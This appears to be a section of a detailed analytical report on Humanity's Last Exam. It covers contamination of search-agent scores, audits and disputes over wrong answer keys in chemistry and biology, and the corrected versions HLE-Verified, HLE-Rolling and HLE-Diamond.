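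In mid-2025, Han and colleagues also tested search agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. They suspect that the companies' tools could not read the site's previews. Agents have since become much better at opening pages that are hard to load.

A year later Wang and colleagues studied how an agent used what it found. They distinguished searches that only listed a suspicious site, such as Hugging Face or an exam revision site, from pages that contained the question without its answer and from pages that contained both. They report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4% on HLE's biology and chemistry questions.

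That figure is probably too high as an estimate of copying. It matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 where no suspicious site came up (20.8%). But on 66 of the other 72 questions, the agent only saw a suspicious link in its results. It opened a page with the full question and answer for just three questions, and got all three right. Without those three, its score would have been 23.3%, a difference of 1.5 points. Wang and colleagues' method for spotting leaked answers missed about one in six on another medical test that people had checked by hand, so it may have missed a few more copied answers here, each of which would move the score by two thirds of a point.

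Older tests have leaked far more than HLE. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of American medical licensing questions. Its accuracy was 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks hardly changed its score. HLE has fewer copies online, but a model can gain much more from each one because it would otherwise miss most of the questions.

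### How developers block the answers

Anthropic described its precautions for Mythos Preview in the most detail. It blocked sites known to discuss HLE, both in the search tool and in the tool that opens pages. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the record of every attempt and flagged those in which Mythos Preview seemed to have taken an answer from a source about the exam. Anthropic marked the confirmed cases as wrong.

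Marking them wrong is strict, since Mythos Preview might have solved some of those questions unaided. The list is the weak point because it can only cover sites that somebody has noticed, and new copies keep appearing. Han and colleagues point out that researchers add to the problem when they publish their agents' logs, which can contain questions and answers. They still published their own logs, as did Wang and colleagues.

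Han and colleagues want developers to say what they blocked whenever they publish a score with tools. Wang and colleagues would go further and have every agent search the same closed collection of documents, which nobody could contaminate later. Scores would then be comparable, but they would no longer measure how well a model navigates the real web, which is a large part of what people use these agents for.

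### Whether models have seen the questions in training

A model that learned some of the questions in training could score higher even when working alone, and blocking web pages would not prevent this. Every model in the table from mid-2025 onwards came out after the questions became public.

The organisers could use their private questions to check for memorisation. They now have two private sets, one from the original collection and one from the thousands of questions people submitted after the launch, but Scale Labs still publishes no scores on either. It is unclear why, since a pair of scores for each leading model would settle much of the argument about memorisation. In September 2026 the organisers also moved some of the harder private questions into an updated public version of the exam, so those questions can no longer be used for this check.

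Those numbers matter because models may have seen the public questions. For an older test of school mathematics, researchers wrote a new set of similar problems, called GSM1k, and found signs that many families of models had seen the public ones. With HLE, outsiders can only reason from the scores. A model that had memorised the whole public file would score close to 100%, matching even the wrong answers in the key, but the best model working alone scored about 55% in late 2026. Wholesale memorisation is therefore very unlikely. Exposure to a few hundred questions is harder to rule out, and memorising 100 answers that a model would otherwise have missed would raise its score by four percentage points.

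## The audit of chemistry and biology answers, and the organisers' recount

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI agents for scientific research, reported that about 30% of HLE's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Its staff had tested their own agents on those questions, found many of the questions puzzling, and compared the answer key with the published literature. By September the organisers had added their own, lower counts to their paper. Both sides accept that a sizeable share of the answers are open to challenge, but they disagree about how large that share is and whether those answers should be called wrong.

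### How FutureHouse checked the answers

The audit covered the 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology, about an eighth of the exam. An AI agent that searches scientific papers compared each official answer, and its author's reasoning, with published research. The agent flagged 53.3% of the questions, about 171, as conflicting with the literature.

FutureHouse then had experts in biology and chemistry judge a sample of 150 answers. They found that published research directly contradicted 44 (29.3%) and supported 77 (51.3%). The remaining 29 (19.3%) were right or wrong depending on what the reader assumed. The "about 30%" in FutureHouse's headline covers only the 44 contradicted answers.

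The agent found fault with many more answers than the experts did. If the sample was representative, the agent had flagged about 80 of those 150 questions, while the experts found only 44 answers contradicted. So at least 36 flags, nearly half, were false alarms or borderline cases. Many were probably borderline, since the 44 contradicted answers and the 29 that depended on assumptions add up to 73, which is close to 80. That would make sense, because papers report results under different conditions, and an agent searching for conflict can usually find one that seems to disagree. The 53.3% is therefore the share of questions worth checking, and quoting it as an error rate exaggerates what the audit found.

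The experts' standard has limits too. Papers contain mistakes, so an answer that contradicts one can still be right, and an answer can be wrong without anyone having published the correction. The literature is a reliable check on established facts in pharmacy or anatomy, but less so on a result that only one laboratory has looked at.

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported the finding to a wider audience and described the faulty answers as "incorrect or misleading", which is looser than "contradicted by published research". Readers can also easily forget the words "chemistry/biology". If 29.3% of the 321 questions have contradicted answers, that makes about 94 questions, or 3.8% of the exam. Applying the percentage to all 2,500 questions would give more than 700, but the audit covered no mathematics, physics or history.

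FutureHouse believed that the difficulty filter and the five-minute rule for reviewers had together produced "gotcha" questions so contrived that they confused the people who wrote and reviewed them.

### The margin of error

FutureHouse gave its result as 29 ± 3.7% and called this a 95% confidence interval, meaning a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 samples out of 100. The margin is too small for that. When someone measures a share p on a random sample of n questions, the typical distance between the measured share and the true one is the standard error:

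standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.293 and n = 150, the standard error is √(0.293 × 0.707 / 150) = 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points. The published margin is therefore one standard error, and a range that wide on either side captures the true value about 68% of the time. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 7.3 points, either way, from 22% to 37%.

The formula assumes that the sample is a tiny part of a much larger collection, but FutureHouse sampled 150 of the 321 questions, nearly half, so only the other 171 remain uncertain. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by √((321 − 150) / (321 − 1)), about 0.73, which reduces the 95% margin to 5.3 points and narrows the interval to 24–35%. This interval is better for a reader who cares about these 321 questions in particular, provided that FutureHouse drew its sample at random. It is still wider than the published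 one.

The error in the published margin affects how the audit compares with the organisers' recount. The organisers reported that 25% of answers in a similar set of subjects drew an objection from at least one reviewer. Both corrected intervals include 25%, but FutureHouse's range starts at 25.6% on the published margin, which makes the two results seem to conflict.

This kind of interval doesn't account for the experts' own mistakes. If they tended to favour a published paper over a correct but unusual answer, the 29.3% would be too high, and checking all 321 questions the same way would not correct this bias.

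### Oganesson, ampoules and snakeflies

FutureHouse printed several of the questions it objected to, and three of them show how different the faults can be.

The question about oganesson asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The noble gases are the elements in the last column of the periodic table, such as helium and neon, which hardly react with anything. The keyed answer is oganesson, an artificial element at the bottom of that column, of which physicists have only ever made five atoms. FutureHouse raised several objections. Chemists predict that oganesson would be a solid, and some argue that it is too reactive to count as noble. Published estimates of how much of each noble gas the Earth contains, including one from 2002, omit it.

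The question's wording allows more than one reasonable answer. It asks about a gas and about the Earth's matter, and a person who takes those words at face value would say radon, which occurs naturally in tiny amounts. A defender of the key could argue that oganesson is in the right column of the periodic table and that nothing is rarer than a handful of atoms. But an atom of oganesson decays in under a thousandth of a second, so at almost any moment in 2002 there was none on Earth, and whether an element with no atoms is the rarest or simply absent is a matter of definition. FutureHouse also complained that the question was trivia and nowhere near doctoral research, which is fair but has no bearing on whether the answer is correct.

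The ampoule question, from hospital pharmacy, asks for the "beyond-use date" of a single-dose ampoule punctured in a sterile environment, meaning the time after which staff must not use the contents. An ampoule is a sealed glass container that a pharmacist snaps open, unlike a vial, which has a rubber stopper that a needle can pierce. The answer key gives one hour. The question's author cited chapter 797 of the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets American standards for preparing sterile medicines, and stressed the difference between "one hour" and the usual advice to use an ampoule immediately.

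According to FutureHouse, the one-hour limit in that chapter covers single-dose vials and not ampoules, so the correct answer is to use the ampoule immediately. An independent expert agreed. FutureHouse also found a likely source of the mistake, a slide in a 2019 presentation on the California pharmacy board's website that could be misread as giving ampoules an hour too. The question's wording suggests the same confusion, because people puncture vials but break open ampoules. Anyone can check this against the standard, and if FutureHouse has read it correctly, the key is wrong.

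The mistake may well have got the question past the difficulty filter, since a model that knew the rule would have answered "immediately" and been marked wrong. FutureHouse also noticed that AI research tools that search the web tend to find the misleading slide and repeat the one-hour answer, which the model judge would mark correct.

The snakefly question is harder to judge. Snakeflies are long-necked predatory insects, and the question asks which foods researchers have recorded the adults eating. The options are nectar, pollen from the māhoe tree, fungus, leaf tissue from the karamū shrub, aphids from the tōtara tree, and two combinations of these. The keyed answer is nectar. The question writer reasoned that several papers record snakeflies feeding on nectar, while the māhoe, the karamū and the tōtara grow only in New Zealand, where nobody has found a snakefly.

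FutureHouse could not find those papers. One study of the stomach contents of snakeflies and their relatives found aphids and occasionally pollen, but no nectar. A review of the ecology of the wider group mentioned nectar-feeding in some lacewings but not in snakeflies. FutureHouse concluded that a specialist who researched the question would find "nectar" widely contradicted.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The question is about what people have recorded, so a single obscure observation would make the key correct, and a failed search can't rule one out. FutureHouse itself acknowledged that somebody might once have seen a snakefly drink nectar and recorded it where a keyword search would not find it. The author's reasoning is also shaky, because it relies on the false claim that there have never been snakeflies in New Zealand. According to the *Encyclopedia of Insects*, people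 introduced them there around the start of the twentieth century, although they never established themselves. Nobody has shown that the key is wrong, but it can't be confirmed until someone produces one of the papers the author had in mind.

### Wrong answers and disputed answers

An answer is wrong when the evidence contradicts it and competent people who examine that evidence agree that it does. It is disputed when they still disagree after examining the same evidence, or when the evidence that would settle the matter is unavailable. The ampoule key is probably wrong, and the snakefly key is disputed. The oganesson key starts as a dispute about definitions, but the question does not specify which definition applies, so no answer can be the single correct one and the key counts as wrong here.

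Some faulty questions can be identified by arithmetic alone, without a literature search or expert opinion. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a recheck of the whole exam by Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes a biochemistry question about a protein that forms a group of three and binds a lipid, a fat-like molecule. The masses in the original question did not add up, so it had no solution. In the corrected version, three proteins and three lipids together weigh 101,553 daltons (a dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom). Each lipid weighs 1,501 daltons, which fits cardiolipin, a lipid found in cell membranes, and that leaves exactly 32,350 daltons for each protein.

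Zhai and colleagues rated answers as valid, invalid or uncertain. They rated an answer uncertain if judging it would require an unusual assumption, an authoritative outside source or a specialist they did not have, or if experts still disagreed. In biology and medicine, they rated 58.6% of the answers valid and 38.2% invalid, which left about 3% uncertain. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they rated fewer than 30% valid and most of the others uncertain.

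These percentages cover only the questions that had not passed the team's first check, so they don't show how common errors are across the exam. But they do suggest what sort of errors biology has. When Alibaba's reviewers objected to a biology answer, they nearly always thought they could show that it was wrong, whereas in engineering they usually could not tell whether the answer was wrong. The biology reviewers may have been overconfident, since a reviewer who has never met an unusual fact may call it false when "uncertain" would be fairer.

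### HLE Bio/Chem Gold

Along with its audit, FutureHouse released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a set of 149 questions whose answers it considered reliable. Researchers have since used it to test models on chemistry and biology without the disputed questions. Wang and colleagues probably used this set when they measured the effect of web search on 149 medical questions.

The name "Gold" may overstate how well the answers were checked. FutureHouse's experts supported 77 answers in their sample, only about half of the set's 149. The others must have qualified in some other way, for instance by passing the agent's check or after a correction. FutureHouse described the set as validated by AI and humans, but later users have described it more generously. *Eigen-Agent* (2025), a paper about a system in which several copies of a model work together and retrieve documents, describes the set as curated and corrected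 by domain experts.

The same paper has scores for ordinary models on the set, marked by o3-mini as in the organisers' own tests:

| Model | HLE Bio/Chem Gold | Full exam, without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 30.2% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 | 22.8% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.8% | 21.6% |

The developer of Grok 4 reported its full-exam score, and the organisers measured the other two. Removing the doubtful questions did not make chemistry and biology easy for the models of 2025. With only 149 questions, the 95% margin of error on GPT-5's score is almost seven points either way, so the small differences between the columns mean little. The columns also cover different subjects. A fair test of the effect of removing questions would need the same models' scores on the 321 questions FutureHouse started with.

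The Gold scores offer some support for the answers that FutureHouse kept. The system in *Eigen-Agent* matched the key on 92 of the 149 questions (61.7%) when the researchers counted five attempts at each. When a system works out the same answer as the key, that answer is usually right. The evidence is weaker here because the system could retrieve documents, and some of those could have contained the exam's own answers.

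### The organisers' recount

The organisers measure errors by the expert disagreement rate, the share of sampled questions on which reviewers still disputed the answer key after hearing the author's rebuttal. Phan and colleagues estimate this rate at 15.4% for the whole public set, or about 385 of the 2,500 questions.

The 15.4% estimate comes from the two student audits. Between the audits, the organisers removed or revised suspect questions, including some from authors whose submissions they had often rejected, so the estimate describes the exam after some cleaning. It can't be a simple count from the second sample, since 30 disputed questions out of 200 would be 15.0% and 31 would be 15.5%. The organisers may have excluded a few questions or combined several results. If the estimate rests on about 200 questions, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10% to 20%.

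After FutureHouse's audit, the organisers separately reviewed a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, crediting FutureHouse with the idea. They found an expert disagreement rate of about 18%. Counting every question to which even one reviewer objected would have raised the rate to 25%, which Phan and colleagues describe as close to FutureHouse's number and method. They do not give the sample size, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error for either percentage.

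The organisers present these rates as normal, saying that other well-known machine-learning tests have similar ones and that physicians often disagree about complex health questions. Physicians do often disagree, but that does little to justify the exam's rates. The organisers' own rules for question writers prohibited open-ended questions and subjective interpretations, so a topic on which good doctors differ should not have produced a question.

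They then gave three reasons why outside reviewers are likely to find too many errors.

### Whether one reviewer is enough

The organisers argue that a lone reviewer will dispute some correct answers. They report several cases in which one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper or a basic concept, which showed that the answer key was valid.

Reviewers objected to 25 of every 100 questions, and 18 of those objections still stood after the other reviewers had considered them and the question's author had replied. If exactly those 18 questions are faulty, reviewers wrongly objected to 7 of the 82 sound ones, or about one in twelve. That is a believable error rate for experts working at the edge of their specialities.

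If FutureHouse's experts raised false alarms at the same rate (7 in 25, or 28%), their count would fall from 44 questions to about 32, or 21% of the sample. That would explain most of the gap between 29% and 18%.

The comparison could be less favourable to FutureHouse than it looks. The organisers had several reviewers for each question, which made it more likely that at least one would object. If the 25% counts every question on which any reviewer dissented, a single reviewer would have flagged fewer than 25%, and FutureHouse's experts were stricter than the organisers'.

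The organisers' procedure removes mistaken objections but not mistaken approvals, because nobody rechecks an answer that every reviewer accepts. If reviewers accept one in five wrong answers, a measured error rate of 18% corresponds to a true rate of 22.5%.

The rebuttal also gives a say to the question's author, who has the most to lose. Authors know their questions better than anyone, and some of their rebuttals will have been right, but their names are on the paper and some had won a prize for the question. In the audits of the whole exam, where author and auditor had to agree, the auditors were students and most of the authors were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. A student who disputes a professor's answer in the professor's own field may give way even if the professor is wrong.

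### Answers that rest on laboratory experience

Some questions draw on what contributors had learned in their own experiments. Phan and colleagues say that they included these to test knowledge that is not readily available online, and that such answers are hard for outsiders to verify from the literature.

This would explain why a literature search fails to support an answer, but it explains much less well why a search contradicts one. If only one laboratory has measured something, a reviewer should find no papers about it, and FutureHouse's experts counted an answer as faulty only when published evidence directly conflicted with it. The organisers' argument could cover many of the 44 only if contributors had repeatedly overturned published findings in their own unpublished work. That happens in science, but unpublished results that contradict the literature are a poor basis for exam questions.

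But FutureHouse did not always keep to its own standard. Its case against the snakefly key rests mostly on not finding the records that the author mentioned. If its experts treated other missing sources the same way, some of the 44 are answers that nobody can confirm, and the organisers have a point about those.

The three questions described above are about the definition of an element, a pharmacy standard and the diet of an insect. None needed a laboratory, and in each case the author relied on public sources or general knowledge. The ratings by Zhai and colleagues also count against the argument. If private laboratory knowledge had caused many of the disputes in biology, their reviewers should have marked many of those answers "uncertain", but they marked about 3% that way.

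The argument is also hard to reconcile with the abstract of *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, where the organisers write that every question has a known solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable". A result recorded only in one contributor's notebook is not easily verifiable, and during a review the reviewers cannot verify it at all, because they cannot refute an author who replies "I have seen this happen in my lab". Such a reply could settle a dispute in the author's favour and lower the expert disagreement rate, even if the author misremembered the experiment.

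### Multiple-choice questions that ask for the best option

Phan and colleagues' last argument concerns only multiple-choice questions. They write that difficult closed-ended questions are hard to design, so some require picking the most plausible of the listed options. They say that some outside reviewers did not know this and looked for sources to support the answer as if the question had been open-ended.

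The snakefly question shows how the argument would work. A test-taker who knows that snakeflies do not live in New Zealand can rule out every option that involves a New Zealand plant, including both combinations, which leaves nectar and fungus. Nectar is the better guess for a flying insect with relatives that drink it, even if nobody can find the original record. Because pollen has been found in snakeflies' stomachs, māhoe pollen is a tempting wrong choice for anyone who overlooks the geography.

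But the question asks what researchers have recorded, not which food is most plausible, so FutureHouse was entitled to check the answer against the literature. Many professional exams use "best answer" questions, but they tell candidates so. HLE's standard instructions give models no such hint, and the organisers had asked for questions with one objectively correct answer, so any question asking for the most plausible answer needed to make that explicit.

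The argument also applies only to multiple-choice questions, which make up about 24% of the exam. If the same proportion held among FutureHouse's 44 contradicted answers, about 11 of them would be multiple choice, and excusing all 11 would reduce the audit's result from 29% to 22%. The real effect would be smaller, because the best of the listed options can still be factually wrong, or the key can name the second-best one. However, the share of multiple-choice questions could be higher in biology than elsewhere. The oganesson and ampoule questions offer no options, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

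### How the two counts compare

The five percentages measure different things:

| Count | Questions | What counted as a fault | Who decided | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse's agent | 321 text-only, chemistry and biology | Apparent conflict with published papers | AI agent | 53.3% |
| FutureHouse's experts | Sample of 150 of these | Direct contradiction by published research | Outside experts | 29.3% |
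| Organisers, any objection | Biology, chemistry and health subset | At least one reviewer disputes the key | Reviewers | 25% |
| Organisers, after rebuttal | Same subset | Dispute survives the author's rebuttal | Reviewers, having heard the author | 18% |
| Organisers, whole exam | Samples of 200 from all subjects | Dispute survives the author's rebuttal | Students, authors and organisers | 15.4% |

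The choice of subjects explains little of the difference between the organisers' figures and FutureHouse's. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up about 18% of the exam. If 18% of the answers in those subjects are disputed and the rate for the whole exam is 15.4%, the rate for all other subjects is 14.8%. By the organisers' measure, chemistry and biology are therefore only about three points worse than the rest, well within the margin of error. FutureHouse picked these subjects because its agents work on them, and its audit is not evidence that they are the worst part of the exam.

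The two sets of chemistry and biology questions also differed. FutureHouse left out about 130 questions with images, many of which presumably show drawn molecules. The organisers included health questions, on which they expect more disagreement. Neither difference has an obvious effect on the result.

The definitions matter more, and they weaken the case of FutureHouse's critics. FutureHouse did not count as wrong the 29 answers that depended on assumptions. But if a question leaves out an assumption that changes the answer, it has no single correct answer, and its key should count as wrong. Counting all 29 would raise FutureHouse's figure from 29.3% to 48.7%. That is too high, because some of the assumptions must be ones that any specialist would make without being told, as a chemist would assume that a reaction takes place at ordinary pressure. Still, counting just six of the 29 as wrong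 would cancel about half of the reduction that comes from allowing for mistaken objections.

Requiring a second opinion lowers FutureHouse's figure to about 21%. Including badly specified questions raises it again, and so would counting any wrong answers that reviewers on either side accepted. An error rate between a fifth and a quarter in the chemistry and biology answer keys would be consistent with both sides' findings.

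### What each side stood to gain

FutureHouse had a stake in the audit's result. It builds agents that answer questions from the scientific literature, and it came to the exam by testing those agents on it, so it had reason to welcome faults in the answer key as an explanation for low scores. It counted an answer as wrong if it conflicted with published papers, which is the kind of conflict its agents are built to detect. FutureHouse also publishes three tests for AI in science that compete with HLE for researchers' attention, including LAB-Bench, which has nearly 2,000 questions about biology research. However, it released the questions it trusted, so anyone who doubts its judgement can check them.

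The organisers had more at stake. The audit appeared while *Nature* was considering their paper, which it received on 7 May 2025 and accepted on 25 November. An error rate of almost 30% in its best-known public dataset would also be bad publicity for Scale AI, which sells data. The organisers chose the reviewers, heard the question authors' rebuttals and decided which of their percentages to call the result. The term "expert disagreement" also favours them, because it suggests an open scientific question even when a reviewer and an author disagree because the author made a mistake, as probably happened with the ampoule.

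The organisers nevertheless responded to the audit by reviewing the same subjects again. They published a figure of 18% for them, higher than for the exam as a whole, and promised HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating. Because the organisers had good reason to report a low number and gave the question writers a chance to defend their answers, 18% is a sensible minimum for chemistry and biology. FutureHouse's 29% is not a maximum, because its experts set aside the questions that depended on unstated assumptions.

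## Corrected versions of the exam and how models do on them

FutureHouse and the organisers both checked only samples of the questions, so neither could correct the whole exam. In February 2026 Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba tried to do so by going through all 2,500 questions and repairing those they thought repairable. Every model they tested scored roughly 8 to 11 points higher on the result, HLE-Verified, than on the original. Language models helped at several steps, so how much of that gain to believe depends on how the team arrived at the new answers.

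### How the Alibaba team rechecked every question

The team separately judged each question's wording (with any image), its final answer, and the worked solution its author submitted. Only the wording and the final answer can affect a model's score, because the model judge is not given the worked solution.

Outside specialists first marked each part as valid or invalid and wrote short notes. Several leading models then made eight attempts at the question, and another model compared their answers with the key. When attempts repeatedly disagree with the key in the same way, a reviewer knows where to look. Alibaba's own reviewers made the decision after reading the notes and the models' results. They kept a question unchanged only if they judged its wording and answer sound and saw no serious ambiguity.

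Most questions failed this test and were sent for repair. Two outside teams worked separately on each question, correcting the wording first, then the solution, then the answer. They had to preserve what the question was meant to test, and they reported a question as beyond repair if fixing it would have meant writing a different one. Models also proposed repairs. Alibaba's reviewers then picked one of the versions or combined them, making as few edits as possible.

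The team kept 668 questions as they were, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Another version of the paper gives 641 and 1,170 for the first two groups, so 27 questions apparently moved between them.

These figures don't show that barely a quarter of HLE is correct, because the team kept a question unchanged only when it had positive evidence that the question was sound. The team also concentrated its repairs on mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where reviewers can usually settle who is right, and left many questions from engineering and the humanities uncertain. The "revised" category is also broad. Ten of the 19 kinds of defect on the team's list concern only the worked solution, and one of those ten is unnecessary steps in the reasoning.

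Most of the specialists had master's or doctoral training, and reviewers with doctorates took the contentious cases. People with this training can rework a reaction or a proof, but they are less well placed to overrule professors on their own subjects. The process also gave question authors no chance to reply, unlike the organisers' audits.

### What was wrong in biology and chemistry

Among the questions that failed the first check, more than 92% of those in biology had valid wording, but 38% had a wrong answer. When the team recorded a defect in a biology answer, the answer was plainly incorrect 97% of the time, rather than incomplete, vague or badly formatted. Only 73% of the chemistry questions had valid wording, and over half of their wording defects were notation errors serious enough to distort the meaning.

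Zhai and colleagues found that 38% of the answers to biology questions that failed the first check were wrong. If biology questions failed that check as often as the exam as a whole, about 73% of the time, those wrong answers make up about 28% of all biology answers (0.73 × 0.38), close to FutureHouse's 29%. The same calculation gives 27% for mathematics, which would matter more because mathematics makes up 41% of the exam and FutureHouse did not look at it. Both estimates are rough, because the failure rate could easily differ between subjects.

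Some corrections are hard to dispute. One medical question asks where the damage is when the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye and narrows the pupil, is completely paralyzed. The original answer was the reticular formation, a diffuse network running through the brainstem. The corrected answer is the midbrain, which contains the cells that the nerve grows from.

A mathematics question asks for a formula in n, the dimension of a certain space of differential forms on n-dimensional projective space. When the reviewers worked out small cases, the official formula kept failing. A standard result called the Euler sequence gives the dimension as a difference between two known numbers:

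(n + 1)² − (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 = n(n + 1)/2

For n = 2 this is 9 − 6 = 3, and anyone with the textbook can confirm it.

Neither question looks hard for the leading models of 2024. They may have got past the difficulty filter only because their keys were wrong.

### Scores on the corrected exam

Zhai and colleagues ran seven models on the text-only subset, five times each, with the original key and then with the corrected questions and answers. They also reported separate scores for the questions whose wording or answer they had changed. The last column below is calculated from their figures, as explained after the table.

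| Model | Original | HLE-Verified | Revised questions, before | Revised questions, after | Other questions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% | 36% |
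| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

The correction did not reorder the models, apart from breaking a tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The tie may be a copying error, because the two models have identical scores in both "before" columns and the gain that the paper's text gives for Qwen would put its original score at 29.3%. The text and table differ for six of the seven models, by up to 0.7 points, but this doesn't change the findings.

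Correcting the exam narrowed the gaps between models. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9, and its lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 shrank from 15.5 to 11.8. On the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third to first. There are few of those questions, so each score has a margin of error of about four points either way and the order doesn't mean much.

Calibration error fell by 7 to 10 points for every model on the full set. On the revised questions, GPT-5.2's fell from 63% to 28%. So some of the models' apparent overconfidence came from correct answers being marked wrong because of errors in the key.

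Models' stated confidence on questions with faulty wording also rose by about 2 to 11 points after the questions were repaired, and Zhai and colleagues suggest using low confidence to flag bad questions. That might catch missing conditions and contradictions, but it can't catch wrong answers in the key, because models answer without access to the key. In biology, where wrong answers were the main problem, a confident model answer that disagrees with the key would be a better warning.

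### How many answer keys the revision really changed

Roughly 560 of the revised questions could affect a score, well below 1,143. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the revised questions and 9.95 on the full set of 2,158 text-only questions. If the full-set gain came entirely from the revised questions, they made up 9.95 / 38.0, or 26%, of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. Many of the other revisions must have changed only the worked solution.

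Not all of those 560 had a wrong key either, since some repairs to wording would not have changed the marks. But GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on them, so the correction must have turned at least 210 of its answers from wrong to right. If the new answers are correct, at least a tenth of the text-only subset was faulty, and possibly as much as a quarter, not counting any faults among the uncertain questions. The organisers' 15.4% is within that range.

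### Whether the new key leans towards the models

A question may have a correct but surprising answer, while every leading model gives the same plausible wrong one. If reviewers take the models' agreement as a sign that the answer key is wrong, they may change it to the models' wrong answer. Models then score higher on the corrected exam without having improved, and the exam loses one of its most useful questions.

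Models' answers could influence HLE-Verified at more than one stage. In the first check, a question that strong models kept missing could go back to the experts, so a wrong key that matched the models' answers was less likely to be rechecked. In the repair stage, the model that proposed corrections received the question, the old answer, the old solution and earlier models' responses. Another model then chose one of the proposed repairs or rejected them all. Alibaba's reviewers made the final decision, but they could see the models' proposals.

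One published correction shows how this could go wrong. It concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a fast "draft" model propose the next few words. The slower "target" model accepts each word with a probability equal to its own probability for that word divided by the draft's, capped at 1. The question asked what acceptance rate to expect in a sanity check where the same model is both draft and target. The ratio is then always 1, so by the formula every word is accepted. The original answer was that the rate would be less than 1, because graphics chips use different routines to generate one word at a time and to check several at once, and the two routines round numbers differently.

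Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1 and said the original confused engineering noise with theory. They are right about the algorithm on paper, but people run sanity checks on real software, where an engineer would see the original answer. The question's author may well have written it because models recite the formula. At best for Zhai and colleagues, the wording allows both readings, in which case the question belonged in the uncertain group.

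The scores may be a sign that the corrected key drifted towards the answers that models usually give, but they are ambiguous. The last column of the table gives each model's score on the other 74% of questions, inferred from its original total. All seven models scored higher on the repaired questions than on the others, and the gap was large for the weaker models. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, got about 24% of the other questions right and 43% of the repaired ones. Drift in the key would produce this pattern, since even a weak model can give the usual answer.

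The difficulty filter would do the same, since it let through easy questions with wrong keys, probably including the one about the paralysed eye nerve. Once somebody fixes the key, such a question is easy again. The other questions also include the uncertain ones, some of which must still have wrong keys that lower every model's score. These two effects probably account for much of the difference, but it isn't possible to tell how much from the scores.

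Wrong revisions could explain only a limited part of the gain in scores. If a tenth of the 560 revisions replaced a correct answer with a popular wrong one, and a typical model gives that wrong answer half the time, the model would gain 28 undeserved marks. That is 1.3 points on the text-only subset, out of a total gain of 8 to 11 points.

Human experts made the final decision on every question, and the written policy was that agreement among models did not prove an answer correct. The two repair teams worked independently. The team instructed the models to leave the answer empty if they were unsure, and instructed the model choosing between repairs to prefer an empty answer to an invented one. These instructions help prevent guessing, but not errors that several models make with full confidence. Protection against those errors, which matter most here, depends on the human experts' willingness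 to overrule the models even when they all agree.

Alibaba also builds the Qwen models, one of which was tested, and members of the Qwen team co-wrote the paper. There is no sign of favouritism in the results. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 34.3 points on the revised questions, in the middle of the range, and finished just behind Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained the most.

A blind test would settle the matter. Specialists who had seen neither the key nor any model's answers would solve a sample of the revised questions, and the test would measure how often they reached the new answers. Nobody seems to have published such a test, or any systematic outside check of the revisions. The team released the corrected questions with notes on what it changed and why, so other researchers could run the test.

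Volunteers had also been checking HLE before the Alibaba team published. Zhai and colleagues cite a Reddit thread describing a "forensic" audit of the exam, and a GitHub repository of claimed errors in HLE and in GPQA, an older test of graduate-level science. Volunteers can find real errors this way, but their posts are weaker evidence than a review with stated procedures and second opinions.

### HLE-Rolling

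The organisers first responded to the errors with HLE-Rolling, the version they had promised after FutureHouse's audit. They launched it around October 2025 and update it as people report faults, which gives outsiders a way to get errors corrected for the first time since the bug bounty closed. Phan and colleagues credit HLE-Rolling's contributors in their paper.

The drawback of a changing exam is that its scores mean little without a date. If a model gets 50% in January and its successor gets 54% in June, some of the four-point gain may come from changes to the questions, and checking would require rerunning the older model. Developers have mostly avoided this problem by using the fixed set of 2,500 questions, including those with wrong answer keys. Anthropic's 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 is a score on that set.

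### HLE-Diamond

In 2026 the organisers released HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version with half the questions labelled reasoning and half knowledge. A tricky integral would count as reasoning, and the question about the hummingbird's tail bone as knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis, the organisers cleaned and refined the original questions with input from research communities. This description doesn't specify how many questions they dropped because the key was wrong, and how many because the question was too easy or too obscure to check.

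Diamond has 272 questions with an image, or 27%, compared with 14% in the original exam. If every question came from the original, the organisers kept about 80% of its image questions and only a third of the rest, perhaps because they wanted more images. Alternatively, some questions may be new, which would fit with the organisers' decision in September 2026 to move some of their harder private questions into an updated public version of the exam, probably Diamond.

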